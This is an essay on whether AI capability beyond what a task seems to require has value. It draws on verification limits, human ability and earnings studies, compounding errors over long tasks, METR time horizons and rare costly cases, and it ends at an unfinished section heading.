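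Pesce (2026) argues in *Relative Superintelligence* that the usefulness of AI in general is limited by how well users can check its work. He borrows two terms from the programmer Steve Yegge. A user's *demand horizon* is the point at which even their hardest problem is too easy to show any difference between two models. Their *discernment horizon* is the hardest answer they can judge. Pesce argues that output beyond the discernment horizon is a liability because the user can't tell whether it is right. He thinks the most valuable model is the most capable one whose work the user can still check.

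If so, the limit depends on the user as much as on the task. An experienced engineer designing a bridge could use more of a model's output than a beginner could with the same model.

But Pesce's conclusion is too strong, partly because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The economist Noah Smith mentions in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. The conjecture holds that any function of a certain kind can be run backwards. One such function that gives the same result for two different inputs would refute it, and a mathematician can check that example with ordinary algebra, however hard it was to find.

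Smith adds that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. So AI can also extend what people can judge. Pesce accepts that a stronger model could check a weaker one's work, but he thinks this won't work if AI surpasses people in every field, because nobody could then check the stronger model.

People also benefit from many things they can't check themselves. Most patients can't explain how a drug works, but they take it because trials have shown that it is effective. Such a track record takes time to build and may miss rare failures, but users can rely on it without understanding the answer. An AI that makes fewer mistakes also leaves less to check. In Demirer and colleagues' model, how much human review AI output needs depends on the AI's quality, and review stops being a bottleneck if the output needs none.

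### Limits that intelligence can change

When Amodei proposed thinking in terms of marginal returns to intelligence, he also listed what might limit a very intelligent system. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits slow progress, and the laws of physics make some things impossible.

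Amodei adds that many of these limits are firm only in the short run. A more intelligent system can't make a mouse age faster, but it might invent a laboratory method that doesn't need the mouse. It might also help build a bigger accelerator or improve clinical trials. He therefore expects other inputs to limit intelligence severely at first, then less and less as it finds ways around them. Even the batter can work around a limit to a small extent. He can't reach a ball that passes too far away, but if he judges this correctly and doesn't swing, the pitch usually counts against the pitcher.

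Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that such discoveries could come ten times as fast. One of his examples is CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He also notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for experiments.

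The CRISPR delay is decent evidence that nobody had the idea, although part of the delay may have been due to other things, such as too few sequenced genomes to compare. The tenfold figure is Amodei's own judgement. It also refers to having many more talented researchers, so it supports the value of more researchers at least as much as the value of better ones.

Kording and Marinescu's model doesn't separate these two either. It measures the supply of AI in effective computing power, so doubling the number of copies of a model and making the model cleverer can count as the same increase in *I*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does separate them, in a model of AI research where humans and machines divide up a range of complementary tasks. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more research work, while greater capability also reduces the number of tasks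 that only humans can do.

The difference matters most near the limit. Suppose that ρ is −1, only humans can do 20% of the tasks, and machines can do unlimited work on the rest. More copies of the same AI would add nothing to research output. But if a more capable AI cut the human share to 10%, the limit on research output would quadruple, because half as many tasks would constrain it and each would have twice as many researchers.

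So intelligence that has almost no value while the division of work stays fixed can have a lot of value if it changes that division. This model assumes that greater capability shrinks the human share of the work, so it can't show that this will happen. It also leaves out how a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold research back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists that shortage as a possible bottleneck in AI research, along with data and, if AI turns out to lack good research taste, human labour.

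Amodei expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but he thinks the same decreasing returns will make the effect smaller than people might imagine. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no argument that progress will stop at the level of the best humans.

The physical input may itself depend on intelligence. A reader of Kording's post suggested that robots lack intelligence more than they lack good hardware. If so, AI clever enough to control them would raise *P* directly. A reader of Kording's article with Marinescu similarly objected that AI could design robots and their manufacturing processes.

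Kording and Marinescu reply that if robots take over physical work, one could rename the two sectors the human domain and the machine domain, and the model would still apply. They keep the formula this way but concede much of the objection, because the limit would then come from whatever work people still had to do, and it would rise each time machines took over more of that work. They think machines are unlikely to take over all of it, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more expensive.

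Others disagree about how far this could go. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR thinks AI that could run factories, mines and robots without any human help is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. Even if Cotra is right, building the robots would take materials, energy and time, so intelligence could make *P* grow faster without making it unlimited.

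### Gains that need no greater intelligence

Smith accepts that human intelligence may already be near the point of diminishing returns, as Chollet has suggested. He still expects large productivity gains from AI, but argues that they don't require AI to be much smarter than a person.

The most obvious source of gains is copying. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, whereas companies can run more AI by building more data centres. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. But a firm could get this benefit from copies of a model that was only just good enough, so copying is a reason to want more AI rather than more intelligent AI. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, copying raises *I* and eventually meets the same limit. Smith acknowledges that physical tasks will require robots.

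Smith also expects AI to spread practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. He writes that not even the people at Zeiss know exactly how they do it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees. With enough sensors in a factory, AI could record these tricks and quickly suggest improvements to try. This would get more out of a company's existing machines, so it would help even where machinery is the bottleneck. Smith attributes the benefit to the speed at which AI handles data, not to its raw intelligence. That seems mostly right, though a system with better judgement would presumably waste less time on suggestions that fail.

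Smith's last source of gains is what he calls "cloud laws", regularities in the world that are too complex for a person to grasp but that AI could still use. His example is human language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little success, and then language models learned to write like people even though no one had found the rules. He thinks economies, or physical systems such as plasma, might have similar regularities.

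Smith credits this to a computer's ability to hold huge amounts of data in working memory, so he counts it as a benefit that doesn't require greater intelligence. But if intelligence means how well a system performs cognitive tasks, a system that finds a pattern no person could find clearly has more of it. So unlike copying, cloud laws would be a reason to want AI that is more capable than people, if such laws exist outside language. Smith offers them only as a possibility, and the extra capability would be of little use where the patterns turn out to be chaotic.

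## What human ability shows about going beyond what a job requires

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, but he didn't think it could explain the human mind. Selection gives a species only enough advantage to survive among its competitors, so it shouldn't produce an organ far better than the species needs. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace argued that the brain was such an organ. On a scale where apes' brains averaged 10, he put the brains of the people he called "savages" at 26 and those of "civilized man" at 32. Yet he believed the first group needed to think little more than apes do, and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them. He called the rest "a surplusage of power" and concluded that, although it had no use yet, a higher intelligence had prepared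 it for later use.

Wallace's argument depends on racial prejudice. He wrote of "lower races" and claimed that these people lacked foresight and had no words for abstract ideas. He thought their hunting took no more ingenuity than a jaguar's. These claims were his evidence for how little thought their way of life required. He was relying on premise 2 of the argument against surplus intelligence, that ordinary cases reveal what a task demands, and he got the demands badly wrong.

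In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker describes how Yanomamö hunters catch armadillos. They recognise an active burrow by the insects around its entrance, fill it with smoke from the slow-burning crust of old termite nests, and find the other exits by watching where smoke comes out. On one hunt, after the men had dug several holes without success, one of them knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow. The others put their ears to the ground and dug where they heard the knot.

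Pinker replies to Wallace that people live by working out ways around the defences of plants and animals, which can evolve new defences only over many generations. People use the same reasoning to make tools and traps, remove poisons from food and bargain with neighbours, so they had plenty of use for a large brain. Pinker adds that they can then apply those abilities to abstract subjects, partly through metaphor. The philosopher Chauncey Wright had already made a similar suggestion in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), that whatever a brain can do beyond its owner's needs may be incidental to what it does need to do, above all to use language. For example, an animal that can suck already uses the principle behind a pump, but nobody would say it has a faculty it doesn't need.

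On this account, a brain only as good as its owner's life requires can still do algebra. *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, however, treats human intelligence as far beyond the needs of life on the savannah, and proposes that competition for mates produced it. Such competition would also have made the extra intelligence useful, since a suitor has to do better than rivals rather than reach a fixed standard.

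### The threshold hypothesis

Psychologists have tested a more modest version of Wallace's idea, the threshold hypothesis, which holds that ability helps up to some level and then stops mattering. According to *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, from the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, people most often put that level at an IQ of 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds.

A famous piece of evidence for this idea is a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in 1921. He followed about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs, mostly above 135. Many did well, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys who had scored too low to join the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

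This story is weak evidence. Suppose one person in a million wins a science Nobel, and each of the 1,500 children Terman studied was a hundred times as likely to win one. The expected number of winners among them would still be only 0.15, so the most likely result by far would be none. Perhaps Shockley and Alvarez were very able boys whom the test failed to identify.

### Pay and ability in Sweden and Finland

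Much better evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test taken at 18 or 19. Ability and wages rose together over most of the range, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about one man in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much (Linköping University, 2023).

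The study measures how able high earners are, while the threshold hypothesis is about how much more a person achieves by being more able. These questions can have different answers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 workers are gifted. Among the gifted, 50 earn good wages and 4 earn enormous ones. Among the other 900, 90 earn good wages and 9 earn enormous ones. Gifted people then make up 36% of those earning good wages but only 31% of those earning enormous ones, so average ability is lower at the top, as it was in Sweden. Yet a gifted worker is four times as likely to earn an enormous wage as a worker who isn't gifted.

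Luck can produce this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, explains a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Very able people gain little from a lucky start because they would mostly have succeeded anyway. Moderately able people far outnumber them, so the luckiest of the moderately able take many of the top places. The Swedish researchers suspect that luck and social background matter a great deal among top earners, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023).

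The plateau doesn't appear in Finland. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) used similar military tests and earnings records for more than 300,000 men. Average ability rose more steeply near the top of the earnings range, though even the top 1% of earners averaged only about the 80th percentile in ability. Average earnings also rose with ability across the whole range, again a little more steeply near the top.

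Terviö can't explain why the two countries differ. One suggestion is that the countries' records may separate earnings from capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich. *The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets* (2023) supports the idea that wages leave out something important, because in Swedish data ability predicted capital income almost three times as well as it predicted labour earnings.

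Even complete income records would be a poor measure of what people produce, because an inventor may receive very little of what an invention is worth to everyone else. Terviö cites Finnish research on patents in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Anyone looking only at wages would miss much of this difference.

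### Differences within the top 1%

If ability stops mattering at an IQ of 120, it shouldn't matter among children who are all in the top 1%. Researchers can test this with data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University. Stanley gave the SAT, a university admissions test for people of 16 to 18, to children of about 13. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) explain in *Intellectual Precocity* that if the children had waited until 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum. Their scores would then have hidden the differences between them, and ability would have seemed to stop mattering.

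Lubinski and Benbow say that a fair test of the threshold hypothesis also needs a large sample, rare or demanding accomplishments to count, and enough time for people to achieve them. They divided more than 2,300 participants into four equal groups by their scores at age 13 and compared their lives more than 25 years later. By then 13.2% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter and about 1% of the general population. The top quarter were also more likely to have a doctorate or to have published research.

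Income shows a smaller difference. In the top quarter, 10.5% had an income in the top 5% for the United States, against 4.8% in the bottom quarter. The bottom quarter therefore did no better than the general population, even though everyone in it had been in the top 1% for ability, but they were only in their mid-thirties. Ability would have looked much less useful if the researchers had recorded only income.

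The kind of ability matters as well as the amount. Robertson, Smeets, Lubinski and colleagues found in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010) that a person's overall level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while their balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts the field they achieve it in. Lubinski and Benbow report that, among 160 participants who had published or patented something by the age of 48, mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the field of that work. Adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. A child with more mathematical ability than an inventor needs could still have too little spatial ability.

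The results for the very highest scorers are less clear than Lubinski and Benbow's flat "no" to the threshold hypothesis suggests. They describe two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning, and 15% of one group and 9% of the other held at least one patent. In the top quarter of the larger sample, roughly the top 1 in 400, 13.2% did. This could mean that ability beyond that point adds little to the chance of holding a patent. But some of the highest scorers qualified through verbal ability, which leads more often to books than to patents. These percentages also count a participant who had 43 patents the same as someone with one.

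A more serious objection is that Stanley wasn't a neutral observer. Nature (2016) reports that he wanted to improve the children's chances of changing the world and arranged fast-paced courses for them. The Intrinsic Perspective's *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged* quotes a 2001 paper in which 95% of one group of participants had taken some form of accelerated education. Children with higher scores probably received more help from their parents and the programme, so the help may have caused part of the difference between the quarters. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after controlling for people's level of education and the quality of their university, but those controls can't remove the effect of a good tutor at 13.

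The objection limits what the study can prove about causes, but it doesn't explain the Finnish results, because the army tested conscripts and then didn't intervene in their later lives.

### The whole range of ability

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a threshold above which the benefits of ability level off. They used four studies that followed representative groups in the United States and Britain, 48,558 people in all, from 1957 onwards. They compared how well a straight line and a curve fitted the relationship between ability in youth and each of many later outcomes in work, education, health and social life. The curve should fit better if there is such a threshold.

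Brown and colleagues found that the relationship between ability and outcomes rarely departed from a straight line. Straight lines explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation on average, depending on the type of outcome, and allowing them to bend explained only about another 0.1%. Most of the bends were tiny or did not reappear in another group. The study found no level beyond which higher scores stopped helping, and no sign that high ability did harm.

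This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, because about 4,400 of the participants would have scored above it. It is much weaker evidence against a plateau at the far end of the range, because only about 490 participants would have been in the top 1%, and a plateau among so few people would barely change a curve fitted to everyone. Some outcomes also had almost no relationship with ability at any level, so there was little effect that could level off.

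### Selection and the difficulty of the work

In Sweden, accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament differed in prestige but not in average ability, according to Linköping University. Entry requirements can produce similar averages even when extra ability is valuable, so this finding doesn't show that these jobs make no use of intelligence beyond a certain amount.

Suppose a firm scores applicants out of 10 for ability and out of 10 for diligence, performance is the sum of the two, and the firm hires only people who total 15. (Those who score higher go to a better firm.) One employee has 10 for ability and 5 for diligence, and another has 7 and 8. They perform equally well, so a researcher who studied only the firm's employees would find no link between ability and performance, even though one more point of ability would raise anyone's performance by one point. People who get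 a job with less ability have usually made up for it in some other way, so comparing them with their colleagues hides what ability contributes.

The value of extra ability also depends on how hard the work is. Student records from the University of Oregon suggest that people who scored below about 600 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT very rarely achieved an excellent record in physics or mathematics. History, English and biology had no such cut-off. This cut-off marks the minimum ability needed for success, not the point where more ability stops helping. A clerk copying addresses might easily have all the ability the job can use, while an inventor may always benefit from more.

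### From people to machines

We can't tell from this research whether surplus ability is useless within a particular job, because people with ability to spare often leave for a harder one. If a brilliant cashier becomes a physicist, a study of her life will show a large benefit from her intelligence, even if it never made her a better cashier. The human evidence therefore counts mainly against the general claim that further intelligence adds nothing, and surplus ability could still be useless within many jobs.

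This evidence also covers a narrow range of ability. Everyone in these studies was human, and even the top 1 in 10,000 read at roughly human speed and needed sleep. Results that improve from the least to the most able person may keep improving far beyond that range, or they may level off just past it.

The IQ scale makes extrapolation harder. An IQ score ranks people against one another, so a score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they have 30% more of anything than the average person. Whether returns seem to be growing or shrinking therefore depends partly on the units. In Terviö's data, the upturn among the most able men is clearer when earnings are in euros than when they are in percentiles. Nobody can use this scale to show how far beyond people an AI system is.

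People also gain some of these benefits only by displacing someone else. If everyone became more intelligent, only 5% could still have an income in the top 5%. The results for patents are better evidence that extra ability adds to what a society produces, because a new invention can leave other people better off.

Finally, ability explained at most about a quarter of the variation in Brown and colleagues' averages, and much of the rest presumably came from motivation, health, family and luck. These differences make people hard to compare, but they needn't be a problem with AI. A researcher can give a weaker and a stronger model the same thousand jobs, with the same tools and instructions, and repeat each job until luck averages out.

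## Long tasks and unforeseen difficulties

Comparing two models on the same thousand jobs can only show differences that those jobs bring out. If the jobs are short and routine, the weaker model may do as well as the stronger one, and a buyer may decide that the extra capability is surplus. That buyer relies on premise 2, that ordinary cases reveal what a task requires. The premise fails if the buyer's work is longer than the test jobs, if a few cases are far harder than the rest, or if the work involves problems that nobody mentioned because nobody knew about them.

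### How errors build up

Suppose a model gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the job. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting *H* steps right is *p*^*H*. To find how long a job the model can finish with a success rate of *s*, set the two equal and take logarithms:

p^H = s

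H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*H* is the *horizon length*, the number of steps a system can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make AI progress look slower than it is.

| Accuracy on one step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
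|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps | 90% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 steps | 1,005 steps | 99% |

The first two rows differ by less than one percentage point, which someone testing single steps would barely notice. But on a 1,000-step job, the first model almost never finishes, while the second finishes more than a third of the time. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon, however small the error rate already was.

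This is why progress can look as if it is slowing when it isn't. A model needs a step accuracy of 50% for a horizon of one step, 71% for two, 84% for four, 92% for eight and 96% for sixteen. Each gain in step accuracy is smaller than the last, but each doubles the horizon.

However, the formula does not contradict premise 1. If the job always has 1,000 steps, a model with 99.999% accuracy per step finishes it 99% of the time, and a perfect model would add only one percentage point. So a long job still requires only a certain level of accuracy, but that level is much higher than people would guess from watching one step. The ability to do longer jobs is valuable only if somebody has longer jobs to do.

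The steps of a long task also have to depend on each other. METR, a group that tests AI systems, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Similarly, a model that answers 99% of customer emails correctly will get about ten in a thousand wrong, but those errors won't affect the other replies.

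### An experiment with easy steps

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the models only had to carry out the steps. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

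All the models except the smallest in each family got the first step right almost every time. Anyone who stopped there would have seen no reason to use more than 8 billion parameters. But the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. (With at most four sizes in a family, the researchers sensibly didn't try to fit a law to it.)

Even the best model, the largest Qwen3, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns. Lasting 15 turns corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%, so the models must have become less accurate as they went along.

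To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When the researchers added wrong answers, accuracy fell even for the largest models, an effect they call "self-conditioning". One likely explanation is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a string of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another mistake.

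Making models larger didn't fix this problem, but letting them reason did. Qwen3 models that could think before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. A later study of the same models, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), found that inserting blocks of text into the conversation harmed a running count far more than the handling of each new item. Testing only the handling of single items would have missed most of the damage.

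These results describe models from 2025, most of them small even for that year. Sinha and colleagues also gave that year's leading models whole lists of words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula applied exactly, GPT-5's step accuracy would be about 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 99.81%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would account for an eighteenfold difference in length.

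An obvious objection is that a very short program would add up the numbers perfectly, and quite a weak model could write one. Sinha and colleagues accept that tools can take over some of the work, but reply that many steps in real jobs are too vague to turn into a program, and that a model still has to call the right tools reliably. They also say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. The experiment is good evidence that single-step tests can hide large differences between models, but much weaker evidence about which jobs need the larger model.

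### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only to get a simple result, and the errors in their experiment were not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks as an open question.

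Correcting errors can greatly increase the length of the tasks a system can complete. If a system with step accuracy *p* catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). A model with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine out of ten errors therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of 693 steps, instead of 69. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect.

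A person can catch the model's errors. A model with 99% step accuracy, working alone, has about one chance in a thousand of finishing a 690-step job without an error. Suppose someone checks the work every 69 steps and sends the model back to the last good point if anything is wrong. Each stretch succeeds about half the time, so it takes two attempts on average. The model can then finish the whole job in about 20 attempts instead of 10, which takes twice as much computing, plus the checker's time. Something like this already happens at OpenAI, where more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026).

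Another way to catch errors is to run each step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts at 99% accuracy, the majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000, which gives a horizon of more than 2,300 steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used repeated attempts at individual operations to help a model carry out MD5, a procedure that turns any file into a short code, through a chain of 196 dependent tool calls. The paper presents this as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. Sinha and colleagues, however, found that majority voting gave only marginal improvements on their task and didn't match the gains from a larger model. Copies of one model may often make the same mistake, which makes the majority wrong too.

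*LEAD* (2026) recommends splitting long tasks into isolated steps, and finds that this isolation does more to make long tasks reliable than shortening the model's input. It also warns that errors still compound in larger models, although these models make fewer errors per step. This doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, because a better model still has a longer horizon, even though any accuracy below 100% makes that horizon finite.

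So a long task requires more of the whole system, including the software and people around the model. Chen and colleagues report that this software often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does. If the work can be checked, a buyer may therefore gain more from improving the checking than from renting a smarter model. But checking doesn't help much when the model can't do a step. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from chance errors adding up, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Running the same agent again would not have helped on the third where it always failed.

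### Horizons in human time

METR measures the length of tasks in human working time instead of steps. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. She had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but weeks later that looked much too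 cautious.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Two models that pass nearly every task will look equally good, and the better one's extra capability will look like surplus. Stanley avoided this problem by testing gifted children early.

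METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that exponential progress continued on some capabilities, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful, so today's best models have no surplus intelligence for work like that.

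The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is more trustworthy than the figure for any one model.

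Figures from everyday work are lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed the research tasks that staff gave them. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Staff also changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

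Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures with forecasts based on METR's measurements. For the leading models in September, he puts the benchmark-based horizon at 80% success at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. But 80% is a harsh standard for messy work. If one delegated task in five is impossible or too badly described for anyone to complete, no model can reach it. Some of the gap may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models, an objection Naam also takes up.

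Whichever figures are more accurate, models succeed less often as tasks get longer. A firm that tests a model only on ten-minute jobs therefore can't tell from the results how reliably it will do a day's work.

### Rare hard cases

A buyer can misjudge short tasks too, if a few of them are unlike the rest. Suppose an online pharmacy uses a model to answer 10,000 requests. 9,700 are easy, such as questions about opening hours. Another 290 are hard, such as muddled refund claims, and each failure costs the pharmacy $5. The last 10 are very hard, such as questions about unusual combinations of medicines, and each failure costs $2,000.

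| Model | Requests it can handle | Success rate | Cost of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Easy | 97% | $21,450 |
| Better | Easy and hard | 99.9% | $20,000 |
| Best | All | 100% | $0 |

Moving from the basic model to the better one raises the success rate by 2.9 percentage points and saves $1,450. Moving from the better one to the best raises it by only 0.1 points but saves $20,000, nearly fourteen times as much. A manager who looked only at the success rates would probably think the first upgrade was worth having and the second was unnecessary.

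A small trial wouldn't correct this impression. If the pharmacy tried the models on 50 typical requests, there would be a 95% chance that none was very hard, in which case the better model and the best one would both get full marks. Even the basic model would get full marks about one time in five. To have a 95% chance of including at least one very hard request, the pharmacy would need to try about 3,000.

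The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the cost of failing a very hard request. If that were also $5, the best model would save only another $50. The last 10 requests matter more than the other 290 only if each failure on them costs more than $145. The hardest cases may not be the most expensive ones. A wrong answer to a very hard question about tacos leads at worst to a disappointing dinner. Rare cases that are both hard and costly are easy to imagine in medicine, law or the control of machinery, but a buyer needs evidence about their own work to know how many there are.

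The example also assumes that the best model can handle the very hard requests. If the necessary information about a combination of medicines doesn't exist, no model can supply it. But a model could still avoid most of the damage by identifying the question as one it can't answer and telling the customer to speak to a pharmacist. That also takes some capability, though perhaps less than answering the question would.

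### Problems that nobody mentioned

The pharmacy could at least list the kinds of request it expected, which the person who sets a task often can't do. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues this in *Just pick the smarter model* (2026), a reply to people who respond to each new model by saying that the existing ones are already smart enough.

Goedecke gives the example of a bug that sometimes stops people signing up to a website. The owner thinks this is the problem, but the database may also be too small for the traffic, parts of the code may work only by accident, and the site may be losing other sign-ups that nobody knows about. Goedecke writes that a model just clever enough to fix the reported bug is useful, but one that can deal with the underlying problems is far more valuable. On this view, the task required more than the capability to fix the bug, because the owner wanted a working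 sign-up page and described only the problem they could see.

METR describes long tasks in much the same way. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system. Each repair reveals a new problem that nobody could have listed at the start and that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Goedecke says that a stated problem "usually" hides others, but he supports this only with the example and his experience as an engineer. Some bugs are small, like the display bug in Raffel's argument for weaker models. But it helps Goedecke's argument a little that small bugs and large hidden problems are hard to tell apart beforehand, because someone would write the same request for either.

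He goes too far when he says that enough intelligence can solve almost all problems. A cleverer model can discover that a database is too small, and perhaps reduce the load on it, but somebody may still have to pay for a bigger one. A model may also lack something other than raw problem-solving ability. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A model with that weakness might work on the wrong problems, even if it could solve every problem it tried.

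Goedecke makes an exception for batch data processing and large, purely mechanical code rewrites, where the owner has already specified what each item needs and the model has less to discover. But he slightly overestimates small models here, because a batch of 10,000 records may include ten that the instructions don't cover, as the pharmacy's requests did.

### Surplus as an option

In finance, an option is a right to do something later without any duty to do it. It can be worth money even if the owner never uses it. Surplus intelligence is similar. Its expected value on each request is

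chance of needing it × gain if needed

The pharmacy needs its best model for one request in a thousand, and the extra capability gains it $2,000 on that request, an average of $2 per request overall. The extra capability adds nothing on the other 999 requests, so someone who saw only those would call it useless.

Extra capability may still be worth paying for after a long run in which it was never needed. Suppose it makes no difference to any of 1,000 requests. If the chance of needing it were 0.3% per request, a run like that would still happen about one time in twenty. If the buyer gains $2,000 each time it is needed, it could therefore be worth as much as $6 per request. After 100,000 requests without any need for it, the same reasoning would lower the limit to 6 cents, and the buyer could reasonably stop paying for it.

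The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the chance of unforeseen demands or the gain from meeting them, so a salesman can justify any price by imagining a large enough disaster. The formula at least shows a buyer what to look for, such as how often past jobs turned out to be harder than they looked, and what that cost. The buyer also has to measure the gain against whatever else they could have done at the time, which leads to the best reply on behalf of the smaller model.

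### Passing failures to a stronger model

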